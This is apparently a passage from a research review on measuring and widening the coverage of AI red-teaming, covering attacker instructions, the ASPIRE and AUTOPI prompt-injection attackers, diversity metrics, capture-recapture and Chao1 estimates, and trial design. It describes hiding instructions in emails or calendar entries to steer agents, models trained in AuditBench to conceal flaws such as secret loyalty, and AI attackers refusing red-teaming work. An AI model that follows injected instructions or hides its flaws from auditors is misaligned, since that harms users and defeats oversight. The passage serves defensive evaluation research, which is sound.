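Feffer and colleagues studied ordinary differences between sets of instructions. After reviewing 228 exercises and methods, they took five texts written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The broadest instructions might name only physical harm, while the narrowest would also name loss of life and one specific dangerous task.

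This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, which Gemini 3.8 Flash judged.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
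| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Broad | 18.3% |
| Moderately specific | 16.1% |
| Very specific | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They found the same general patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target, so the results aren't limited to small open models.

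The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks implies. The researchers combined each of the five texts with every kind of harm and level of detail, but they didn't randomly assign which texts had examples or definitions. The texts came from different organisations and differ in many other ways, which could also explain the results. Length varied a little more freely, but the researchers didn't control it either.

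Naming a different kind of harm typically changed an attack's odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as attacking a different model, which changed them by a factor of about 1.31. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, roughly the average here, those factors would raise the chance to about 20% and 21%.

More detailed instructions raised the success rate for some harms and lowered it for others. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For harm to autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with broad instructions to 15.3% with very specific ones. Against GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but more specific ones succeeded only about 5% of the time, apparently because the model detected the danger and refused. That lower rate partly reflects the target's safety rather than bad instructions.

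Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a red-teaming exercise covers is largely a design decision, because the exercise can't show that a system is free of harms the instructions never mentioned. That follows from how red teaming works, but their experiment didn't count types of failure. Examples might raise an attacker's success rate by encouraging it to repeat them. The MBA students who saw sample objectives missed more of their other objectives, and these results don't rule out a similar effect on AI attackers.

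All the attackers were AI models, and none of the 45 sets included a blind-spot prompt. The experiment shows that rewording instructions can change what an AI attacker achieves, but it doesn't show whether telling the attacker that something is missing would help.

### Sending the attacker somewhere new

ASPIRE, the system that He and colleagues built at Google, has a component closer to a blind-spot prompt. The system tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Before attacking, ASPIRE examines the agent's tools and maps routes by which hidden instructions might lead to a harmful action. After each round of tests, it updates the map to show which routes have worked, which seem blocked and which remain untested.

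Two AI models then use the map. The "explore" model proposes tests of neglected routes and of harms the system hasn't yet managed to cause. The "exploit" model repeats and extends attacks that look promising. The researchers also ran the system with each model alone.

| Models in use | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
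| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploring found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as exploiting, despite a lower success rate. Judging by success rate alone would have favored the narrower search. He and colleagues count each distinct combination of a harm, a method and a place where the attacker can hide instructions as one vulnerability. A weakness that works in both emails and calendar entries would count twice, so 81 vulnerabilities may have far fewer underlying causes. Still, this count comes much closer to measuring coverage than a count of shared words does.

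The comparison exaggerates what a change of instructions could achieve. The exploit model could work only on candidates from the initial examination, so it had little chance to explore beyond them. The system with both models may also have run more tests than the others, since each model could propose up to eight per round. That could explain some of its lead over the exploring model alone, but not the gap between the two models when each ran alone.

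The explore model also had a detailed map of where it had and hadn't looked. When the researchers removed the map, the system's success rate fell to zero. They had designed the system around the map, so this doesn't prove that a simpler attacker would need one. But it is a good reason for a manager to attach a record of past attempts to any request for something new, because an AI attacker can't give a useful answer about what it has missed without information about what it has already tried.

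An attacker can also explore by working through a list. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, used a catalogue of 34 techniques for hiding instructions, divided into 132 more specific ones. Their attacker can take one ready-made attack and keep rewriting it, or it can write an attack for every entry in the catalogue and then rework the failures. They compared the two strategies on about 950 simulated situations, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target and up to 529 attempts at each.

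Rewriting the ready-made attack succeeded in 67.0% of the situations, using 20 of the 34 techniques. Working through the catalogue succeeded in only 42.9%, but it found more ways to break the model, using 31 techniques. Each search stopped at its first success in a situation, so the order of the catalogue affected which techniques counted as successful.

The researchers used the same catalogue to guide the attacker and to measure its coverage, which could have favoured their method. To make the comparison fairer, they had another AI model label the successful attacks without showing it which attacker had written each one, and they compared the attackers at 98 successes each. The catalogue search averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for the broadest of three rival attackers and 16.5 for the one that succeeded most often.

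Exploring didn't always mean fewer successes. Against a more robust model, Claude Haiku 5.5, both strategies succeeded in 6 of 97 situations, but the catalogue search used nine techniques and rewriting the ready-made attack used five. In a separate set of 41 situations where the ready-made attack fit poorly, rewriting succeeded in 12 and the catalogue search in 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that rewriting works best when the original attack nearly works.

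AI companies have begun to build this idea into their attackers. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques, not just new wordings. OpenAI also had to deal with narrowing in GPT-Red, which settled on a small class of strategies when it trained against a single opponent.

### Asking an attacker to criticise itself

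Many automated attackers already use a form of self-critique. In the AUTOPI experiments, the same AI model wrote the attacks and diagnosed the failures. After a failed attempt in the rewriting stage, it classified the failure and explained it in a sentence. It then used this feedback to write a different version of the attack with the same technique.

This kind of critique focuses on why an attempt failed, whereas a blind-spot prompt directs the attacker to what it hasn't attempted. If the shop's attacker learns that its sad story failed because it was implausible, it can write a more plausible one. That deepens the search but gives the attacker no reason to move from refunds to privacy.

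Self-critique can still increase coverage if it helps a technique work for the first time. Adding the rewriting stage to the catalogue search raised the number of techniques that worked from 26 to 31, and the share of situations in which the search succeeded from 24.4% to 42.9%. However, it also increased the maximum number of attempts per situation from 133 to 529, so the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the critique.

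ASPIRE also carries lessons from one run to the next. It looks for turning points in its earlier searches, such as a recovery after switching from one hiding place to another, and saves advice about when to make a similar switch. With this memory, average success rates rose by about seven percentage points. The advice could plausibly widen a search, since some of it covers when to abandon a route that no longer yields anything new. But the reported gain is in success rates, which could rise without the search finding any new type of failure.

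A direct test would stop an AI attacker halfway through and show two copies of it the record of its attempts. One copy would be told to name kinds of failure it hadn't tried and test them, and the other would be told to continue. Both would have the same number of attempts left. The first copy's answers might still leave large gaps, because any model reviewing its own work, including Feffer and colleagues' attacker when it follows its instructions, relies on the same knowledge that produced the first list. Models asked to predict the cruxes of their own forecasts also gave sensible answers that often didn't match what happened.

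### Asking for varied answers

AI models tend to repeat themselves even when their task isn't narrow. *PRISM* (2026) describes how, after the later stages of training, models return to a small set of familiar ideas when asked the same question many times. Researchers call this mode collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it partly to the people who rate answers during training, because they tend to prefer familiar text and the model learns to produce whatever is most typical.

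If the shop's manager asks an AI model a hundred times for one way the chatbot could fail, many of the answers may be that it gives undeserved refunds. One proposed remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the manager asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, and then chooses among them according to those estimates. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other prompting methods for getting more varied answers, including one that adds random strings of characters.

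Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a long list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many correct answers, measuring what share of those answers each model gave. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% with an ordinary request for all of them and 87.2% with a version that asked for probabilities. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with the probability version, covering 93.8% compared with 92.4%.

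The length of the list mattered far more. With the ordinary request, GPT-4o covered 48.2% of the answers when it could give up to 10, and 89.8% when it could give up to 50. The MBA students also listed more objectives when the target was higher, so it seems sensible to ask both people and AI models for a specific and fairly large number.

However, those questions had known answers, and a model that has learned the answers only has to recall them. The ways a new chatbot can fail are partly unknown. A list of 50 possible failures may be a good place to start, but the attacker still has to test them, and some may be the same failure described in different words.

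### Why results from people may not carry over

Unlike human testers, who each have different experiences, copies of an AI model all have the same training. Personas can change what the copies write about, but they add no knowledge. If the model has no information about how Turkish speakers phrase a complaint, its output under a Turkish persona will be guesswork.

The guesses may also be stereotypes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated personas were fairly stereotypical and fell far short of people's real experience. They recommend checking who is missing from a collection of personas and how it portrays the people it includes. They also suggest describing a persona's actions and situation instead of what their group is supposedly like. For example, "works nights and contacts the shop at 4 a.m." gives an attacker more to test than a nationality and an age.

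Using a different attacker may be a better way to add knowledge or habits. The three rivals to AUTOPI each made 21 or 22 of the 34 techniques work, but together they covered 28. Those 28 included the three that AUTOPI's catalogue search had missed, so all four attackers together covered the whole list. Three of the four, including AUTOPI, used the same Qwen model to write their attacks, so much of the difference between those three probably came from how they searched rather than what the model knew. The model can matter too. When He and colleagues put different models in charge of ASPIRE, Gemini 3.7 Flash spread its successes fairly evenly across kinds of harm, while the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite concentrated on a few.

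AI attackers can also refuse the work. GPT-OSS 120B refused to rewrite harmful goals for IBM's personas, so the researchers used Llama instead, which consistently refused one of the 50 goals. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. A human tester may also hold back from an unpleasant attack, but can tell the manager. An automated system might just record a failed attempt, and someone reading the results could wrongly conclude that the target had resisted an attack. Morasso and colleagues warn that an attacker's safety training may lead it to neglect certain weaknesses altogether.

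An AI attacker can repeat an attempt with little computing time. The catalogue search sent more than 300,000 attempts to Qwen3.6-35B, at about 0.6 seconds of processor time each. A persona or prompt that helps only one attempt in a thousand could therefore still be worth using, though not for a person with only an afternoon to spare. But running so many attempts also makes it easy to collect thousands of near-copies. IBM's researchers added a filter for attempts that were too similar in meaning, and it removed between 35% and 44% of attempts, even though the attackers were using six different personas. The filter saved many queries, but with one of the smaller attackers it also cut the success rate from 98.7% to 87.3%, so some of the near-copies had been worth trying.

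## How could a gain in coverage be measured?

Filtering out near-copies gives a red team a cleaner list of findings but doesn't show how much the list is missing. Nobody knows how many types of failure a real AI system has, so a red team can't calculate its coverage directly.

A manager who only wants to know whether a prompt helps can partly avoid this problem. If a team without the prompt finds 10 types of failure, and a comparable team with it finds 13 on the same chatbot, the prompted team's coverage is 30% higher whatever the total is. But the total still matters for deciding what to do next. If the chatbot has 16 types of failure, the prompted team has found most of them. If it has 500, both teams have found only a small fraction, and the shop may need a different kind of search.

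### Success rates

Attack success rate doesn't measure the number of failure types, and it can mislead even as a measure of yield. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison of two ways to attack Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The first method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the second on 31%. But the researchers collected 392 answers to each request with the first method and picked the most promising, while they collected only one with the second. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

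Simply repeating a request can appear to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. In the critique's test, 83% of 160 unaltered requests succeeded at least once when each was sent to a Llama 2 model 50 times. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

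Judges' mistakes can also create differences that don't exist. In one calculation from the same paper, two systems each fail on half of all attempts, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it undercounts one system's failures and overcounts the other's, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. A persona could have a similar effect if it led a chatbot to give odd answers that the judge tended to misclassify.

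Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, raises the different objection that an attack can have a high success rate but barely distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose one attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, while another breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. Five failures in a row by the first attack are weaker evidence that a model is safe than a single failure by the second.

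A prompt that widens a search may lower the success rate, because testers will spend more attempts on parts of the system that turn out to work properly. A single success can also be valuable, even without a measured rate, if it reveals a problem nobody had considered.

### Varied wording

Prompt diversity scores that compare words, such as the one in the persona experiments, can rise when prompts are merely reworded. Scores that compare meaning are better because they would rate "refund my sofa" and "I want my money back for the couch" as similar. But they could still rate a story about a sick dog and one about a house fire as very different, even though both exploit the same weakness.

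A good meaning-based score can detect missing topics if researchers have a complete set to compare against. Mordido and Meinel (2020), in *Mark-Evaluate*, tested one on sentences from five topics. When they removed whole topics from the set, the diversity score fell, as it should have. But the score was calculated against a reference set that contained all five topics, and a red team has no reference set containing all of its system's failures.

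### Filling in a grid

Another approach is to make a list or grid of categories and count how many contain at least one failure, but this misses any type of failure that fits none of the categories.

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, an automated attacker found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The attacker also covered all six of the researchers' threat categories, but a category counted as covered after a single result above a set threshold. Six findings, one in each category, would have produced the same coverage score as all 47. Once every category is covered, the score can't rise, even if the attacker finds new types of failure.

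An empty category is also ambiguous, because the system may be safe in that area or the team may not have tried hard enough. Kaur calculates that if a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of missing it. A team that sees no failures in 520 attempts can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174.

Even that is too generous if many of the prompts are similar. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten related ones, and results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1. The 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, by the standard correction that Kaur describes.

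A grid is still a good way to show a manager where testers haven't looked, as long as nobody treats a full grid as a complete search.

### Deciding what counts as one type

Counting distinct types of failure comes closest to what the manager wants to know, but somebody has to decide which findings count as the same type. Software engineers have the same difficulty with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random or altered inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that many inputs can trigger the same bug, so one fuzzer can cause more crashes than another while finding the same number of bugs or fewer.

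Fuzzers often sort crashes automatically, for example by which functions the program was running at the time. *FirmReBugger* (2026) explains that this sorting can count one bug as several if it causes crashes by different routes, or count two different bugs as one.

AI failures are probably harder to sort, because they often can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. The manager can sort them by cause or by harm, but has to apply the same rule to every team.

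If engineers fix one weakness and ten findings stop working, those ten probably had the same cause. This check works less well when the repair involves retraining the model, because retraining can change many behaviours at once.

A manager could also count types of failure twice, first using broad groups and then narrow ones. If the prompted testers are ahead only when the groups are narrow, they may have found variations on known failures rather than new types.

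Some failures matter much more than others, so reporting the number of types found at each level of severity is more informative than combining them into one score. The points given to serious types can decide which team scores higher. Suppose an unprompted team finds eight minor types and two serious ones, while a prompted team finds fourteen minor types and one serious one. If minor types are worth one point and serious types five, the prompted team wins 19 to 18. If serious types are worth ten points, the unprompted team wins 28 to 24. A manager who needs a single score should set the points before anyone sees the results.

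### Estimating the total from two searches

None of these counts shows how many types remain unfound. Biologists have a similar problem when counting the animals in a forest, and one solution is capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch another batch. If many in the second batch are marked, the population is probably small.

For red teaming, one team's findings can take the place of the marked animals. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with a more complicated one and has two teams test it separately. Team A finds 30 types of failure. Team B finds 24, including 12 that Team A also found. Team B has therefore found 12 of Team A's 30 types, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the types, its 24 types are 40% of the total, which must be 60:

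Estimated total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together, the teams have found 42 different types (30 + 24 − 12). If the estimate is right, 18 remain unfound and the teams' combined coverage is 70%.

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, works only if the teams search independently and every type is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 types, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy type and a 15% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team will find 24 types, and about 17 of these will be the same for both teams. The formula will estimate a total of about 34. Together, the teams will have found about 31 types, so they will believe they are more than 90% finished when they have found only about half.

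Shared blind spots cause the same error. Suppose the new chatbot has 100 types of failure, but 40 of them are in areas that neither team thinks about, such as messages in Turkish. If Team A's 30 types and Team B's 24 had come from all 100, the teams would have had about 7 in common. Because both teams search only the same 60, they have 12 in common. The extra overlap makes the formula give 60 instead of 100, so the teams believe their coverage is 70% when it is 42%.

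Specialisation causes the opposite error. If one team concentrates on refunds and the other on privacy, they might find only four types in common. They would have found 50 types between them, more than before, but the formula would give an estimated total of 180 and coverage of only 28%. A manager who gave testers different personas and then relied on this estimate could conclude that the personas had made the search worse.

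### How well the method works in practice

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used results from the NASA developers in the perspective-based reading experiments, from the day they read in their usual way. The researchers formed hypothetical teams of different sizes and compared several formulas, some of which allow for differences in how hard errors are to find or how good inspectors are at finding them.

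The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the formula that Briand and colleagues recommend typically gave a total 27% below the true one. Some of the other formulas were closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate was 15 times the true number.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain, and improved it with a correction drawn from experience. A company that regularly tests similar chatbots might eventually do the same, but it would first need to learn how many failures its earlier estimates had missed. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that engineers still needed more experience of using the method in practice.

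Asking red teamers to estimate what share of the problems they have found may work better than one would expect. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of a document's errors they had found, and the median error of their estimates was zero. But a median of zero can result even when many estimates are far too high or too low, and it is unclear whether red teamers could estimate as accurately for a chatbot as inspectors did for a document of limited length.

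### What one-off findings reveal

A manager with only one team can look at how often each type of problem has turned up. If nearly every type has turned up many times, the team has probably found most of what its methods can find. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others the team hasn't found yet.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing. He borrowed the mathematics from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they have missed in places like rainforests. One of their formulas, Chao1, estimates the total number of types:

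Estimated total = types seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here, f₁ is the number of types found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice.

The other formula comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

Good-Turing coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

In this formula, n is the total number of findings, including repeats. The result estimates the probability that the next finding will belong to a type the team already knows about.

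Good-Turing coverage estimates the probability that the next finding will be of a type already found, which can differ greatly from the share of failure types found. Suppose a chatbot has one very common type of failure and 99 extremely rare ones. A team that has found only the common type, many times, has found 1% of the types. But its Good-Turing coverage will be close to 100%, because its next finding will almost certainly be another repeat.

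Suppose two similar teams test the shop's new chatbot, and one of them gets a blind-spot prompt:

| | Unprompted team | Prompted team |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (n) | 120 | 110 |
| Types seen | 40 | 50 |
| Types found once (f₁) | 16 | 30 |
| Types found twice (f₂) | 8 | 9 |
| Estimated total (Chao1) | 40 + 256/16 = 56 | 50 + 900/18 = 100 |
| Estimated share of types found | 71% | 50% |
| Good-Turing coverage | 0.87 | 0.73 |

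The prompted team has found ten more types from ten fewer findings, yet both estimates make its search look less complete.

This happens because the prompt has led the team into areas where it keeps finding new types of failure. The team has seen thirty types only once, which suggests that many more remain to be found. The unprompted team has mostly seen the same failures repeatedly, so its search looks nearly finished.

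Böhme warns that these estimates apply only to what a particular fuzzer can reach. He compares this to a light trap, which may not attract insects that don't respond to light. Similarly, the unprompted team's estimate of 56 is roughly the number of types it would eventually find if it kept searching the same way, and does not include types the team would never look for.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same total for both teams. If there are 100 types in all, the unprompted team has found 40% of them and the prompted team 50%. The manager could estimate the total from the two teams' combined findings, then work out each team's share of it. Chao1 gives a lower bound on the total, so the true shares may well be smaller.

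### How these estimates go wrong

The number of one-off findings is easy to inflate. Suppose ten of the prompted team's 30 one-off types are rewordings of failures it had already found at least three times. Merging them leaves the team with 40 types, the same as the unprompted team, and lowers its estimated total from 100 to 62, so the prompt's apparent benefit disappears. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies both formulas to text written by AI models, similarly warns that counting paraphrases as separate types inflates the estimate of what remains unseen.

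The estimated total also depends on the formula. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies how many different meanings a model could express in answer to a prompt. One formula it describes divides the number of types seen by the Good-Turing coverage. For the shop's two teams, this gives totals of 46 and 69 instead of 56 and 100. This formula works best when all types are about equally common, which is unlikely for a chatbot's failures. Under both formulas, the prompted team seems to have more left to find, but the estimated amounts differ.

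Red teamers also repeat what works, which can make a search look more complete than it is. Suppose the unprompted team takes eight of its 16 one-off types and produces ten more examples of each. It now has 200 findings but has found no new types beyond its original 40. Since f₁ has fallen to eight, the Chao1 estimate of the total is 44 types, and the estimated share of types found rises from 71% to 91%. Good-Turing coverage rises from 0.87 to 0.96.

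Fuzzers have a similar problem, because many of them build on inputs that have already taken new paths through the code. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer tested a program for reading JPEG images and recorded the different paths its inputs took. After 12 hours, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The estimates settled only after hundreds of millions of inputs, far more than most red teams could try.

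Another fuzzing study gives further reason for caution. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and others later found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs when a fuzzer adapts as it runs.

A manager can reduce the effect of repetition by counting each type only once per tester. If one tester got fifty refunds by telling sad stories, those refunds would count as a single finding. Then f₁ would be the number of types that only one tester found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found.

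Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose another check. Researchers often divide a fuzzer's run into 15-minute blocks and note what it reached in each. Dividing the same run into 60-minute blocks should give about the same estimated total. If it doesn't, the estimate is probably unreliable. A red team could do this with its own records without knowing the true total.

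### Planting failures

A more direct way to measure coverage is to plant failures in the system and count how many the testers find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software testing to a 1972 proposal by Mills. Suppose the shop's engineers plant 20 failures in a test version of the chatbot, and the testers find ten of them, along with 25 failures that were already there. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have also found about half of the failures that were already there, so there were about 50 in total.

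Musa and others objected to this method in 1984 because planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. If testers found half of the planted failures but only a quarter of the real ones, the method would estimate 50 real failures when there were 100.

A red team's score on planted failures also depends partly on how researchers planted them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator found the flaws more easily when the researchers had instilled them with synthetic documents than when they had used examples of the behaviour.

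The AuditBench investigator's most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. This is some evidence that variety helps an attacker find a flaw it doesn't know about. But each model had only one planted flaw, so the benchmark measures whether an investigator finds that flaw, not how many different flaws it can find in one system. A test of a blind-spot prompt would need several unrelated failures in the same chatbot.

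The NASA documents suggest a way to make planted failures more realistic. The researchers put back real errors that people had made while developing the documents or had discovered later in the project. The shop could similarly restore weaknesses it had fixed in earlier versions of its chatbot, as long as the testers hadn't seen them.

Planted failures also help a manager interpret a search that finds nothing. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the problem. If the shop's testers can't find an address leak the engineers planted, their failure to find other leaks is not very reassuring.

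The shop could also compare each team's findings with a master list, much as Bond and colleagues did with students' objectives. The list could combine every confirmed failure from all the testers, customer complaints and reports about similar chatbots. A team's share of this list will be higher than its true coverage if some failures are missing from every source. The manager can add failures that customers report in the months after launch and recalculate the shares. If the prompted testers found more of those failures before launch, that would be particularly good evidence for the prompt, because neither the testers nor the manager chose them.

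### A fair trial of a prompt

A randomised trial could compare the two groups' findings without a reliable estimate of the total. It might work like this:

1. All the testers receive the same training and instructions, then work alone on the same version of the chatbot for 45 minutes.
2. The researchers randomly choose half of the testers to receive the blind-spot prompt. The others receive a neutral message of about the same length, which asks them to keep going.
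3. Everyone has another 45 minutes. For the prompted testers, this includes the time they spend reading and answering the prompt.
4. The researchers combine all the reports, remove anything that shows who wrote them or which message that person received, and put them in random order.
5. Two people who don't know which group each report came from separately check whether they can reproduce the failure, rate its severity and assign it to a type. They then settle their disagreements.
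6. The researchers count the confirmed types that each group found in the second half but not in the first.

The neutral message matters because testers might do better after any interruption. All testers should also have to stay for the full time, unlike the students in the internship experiment.

If the budget allows, a third group could receive a category list. The shop may find that a blind-spot prompt helps, but that spending ten minutes writing a good list helps more.

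The researchers should publish their plan beforehand, including how they will group failures and which result matters most. Kaur recommends this for safety evaluations in general because it stops people from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. The trial would also be more convincing if it used several chatbots, since a prompt might help red teamers find more failures in a chatbot that has many obscure ones but not in one that has only a few obvious ones.

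### How many testers it would take

Suppose testers who receive the neutral message find an average of eight types each, with a standard deviation of three. The researchers want to be able to detect a gain of 20%, or 1.6 types. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The usual formula is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

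The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The calculation is 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 2.56, which is 55.1, so each group needs about 56 people. The number depends heavily on the size of the gain:

| Gain to detect | Extra types per tester | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 221 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 56 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 25 |

A trial with 112 people is large for this field but realistic, since STAR had 225 participants. The study in which people wrote their own personas had only 11, so it would probably have missed a gain of this size even with a better design.

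Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for how well each tester did in the first 45 minutes, before the prompt. If testers' results in the two halves have a correlation of 0.5, about 42 people per group would be enough. A study in which each tester worked both with and without the prompt would need even fewer people, but testers can't forget the prompt once they have read it. They would all have to do the unprompted session first, so it would be hard to tell the effect of the prompt from the effect of practice.

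These figures are averages per tester, so they don't measure how many types the testers find together. To compare combined results, the researchers could form hypothetical teams of five within each group and count the distinct types each team found, as Basili and colleagues did with teams of three.

Fifty-six people can form more than 3.8 million teams of five, but the teams' results aren't independent because, as Briand and colleagues point out, teams with members in common tend to have similar results. One solution is to shuffle the labels "prompted" and "unprompted" among the testers thousands of times, recalculating the difference between the groups' average team totals each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. A small pilot would help the researchers work out how many testers this comparison needs, which may be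 more or fewer than 56 per group.

If testers work in real teams and talk to each other, their results are no longer independent, and the trial needs more people. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the correction that Kaur describes raises the requirement from 56 people per group to about 80, or 16 teams.

The same trial would be much cheaper with AI red teamers, and the researchers could give every run the same number of attempts. However, they would have to count runs rather than attempts. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has carried out only one trial. The same applies to an AI attacker, so the researchers would need to start it afresh dozens of times with each message. Even then, the result would apply only to that attacker, and another model might respond to the prompt quite differently.
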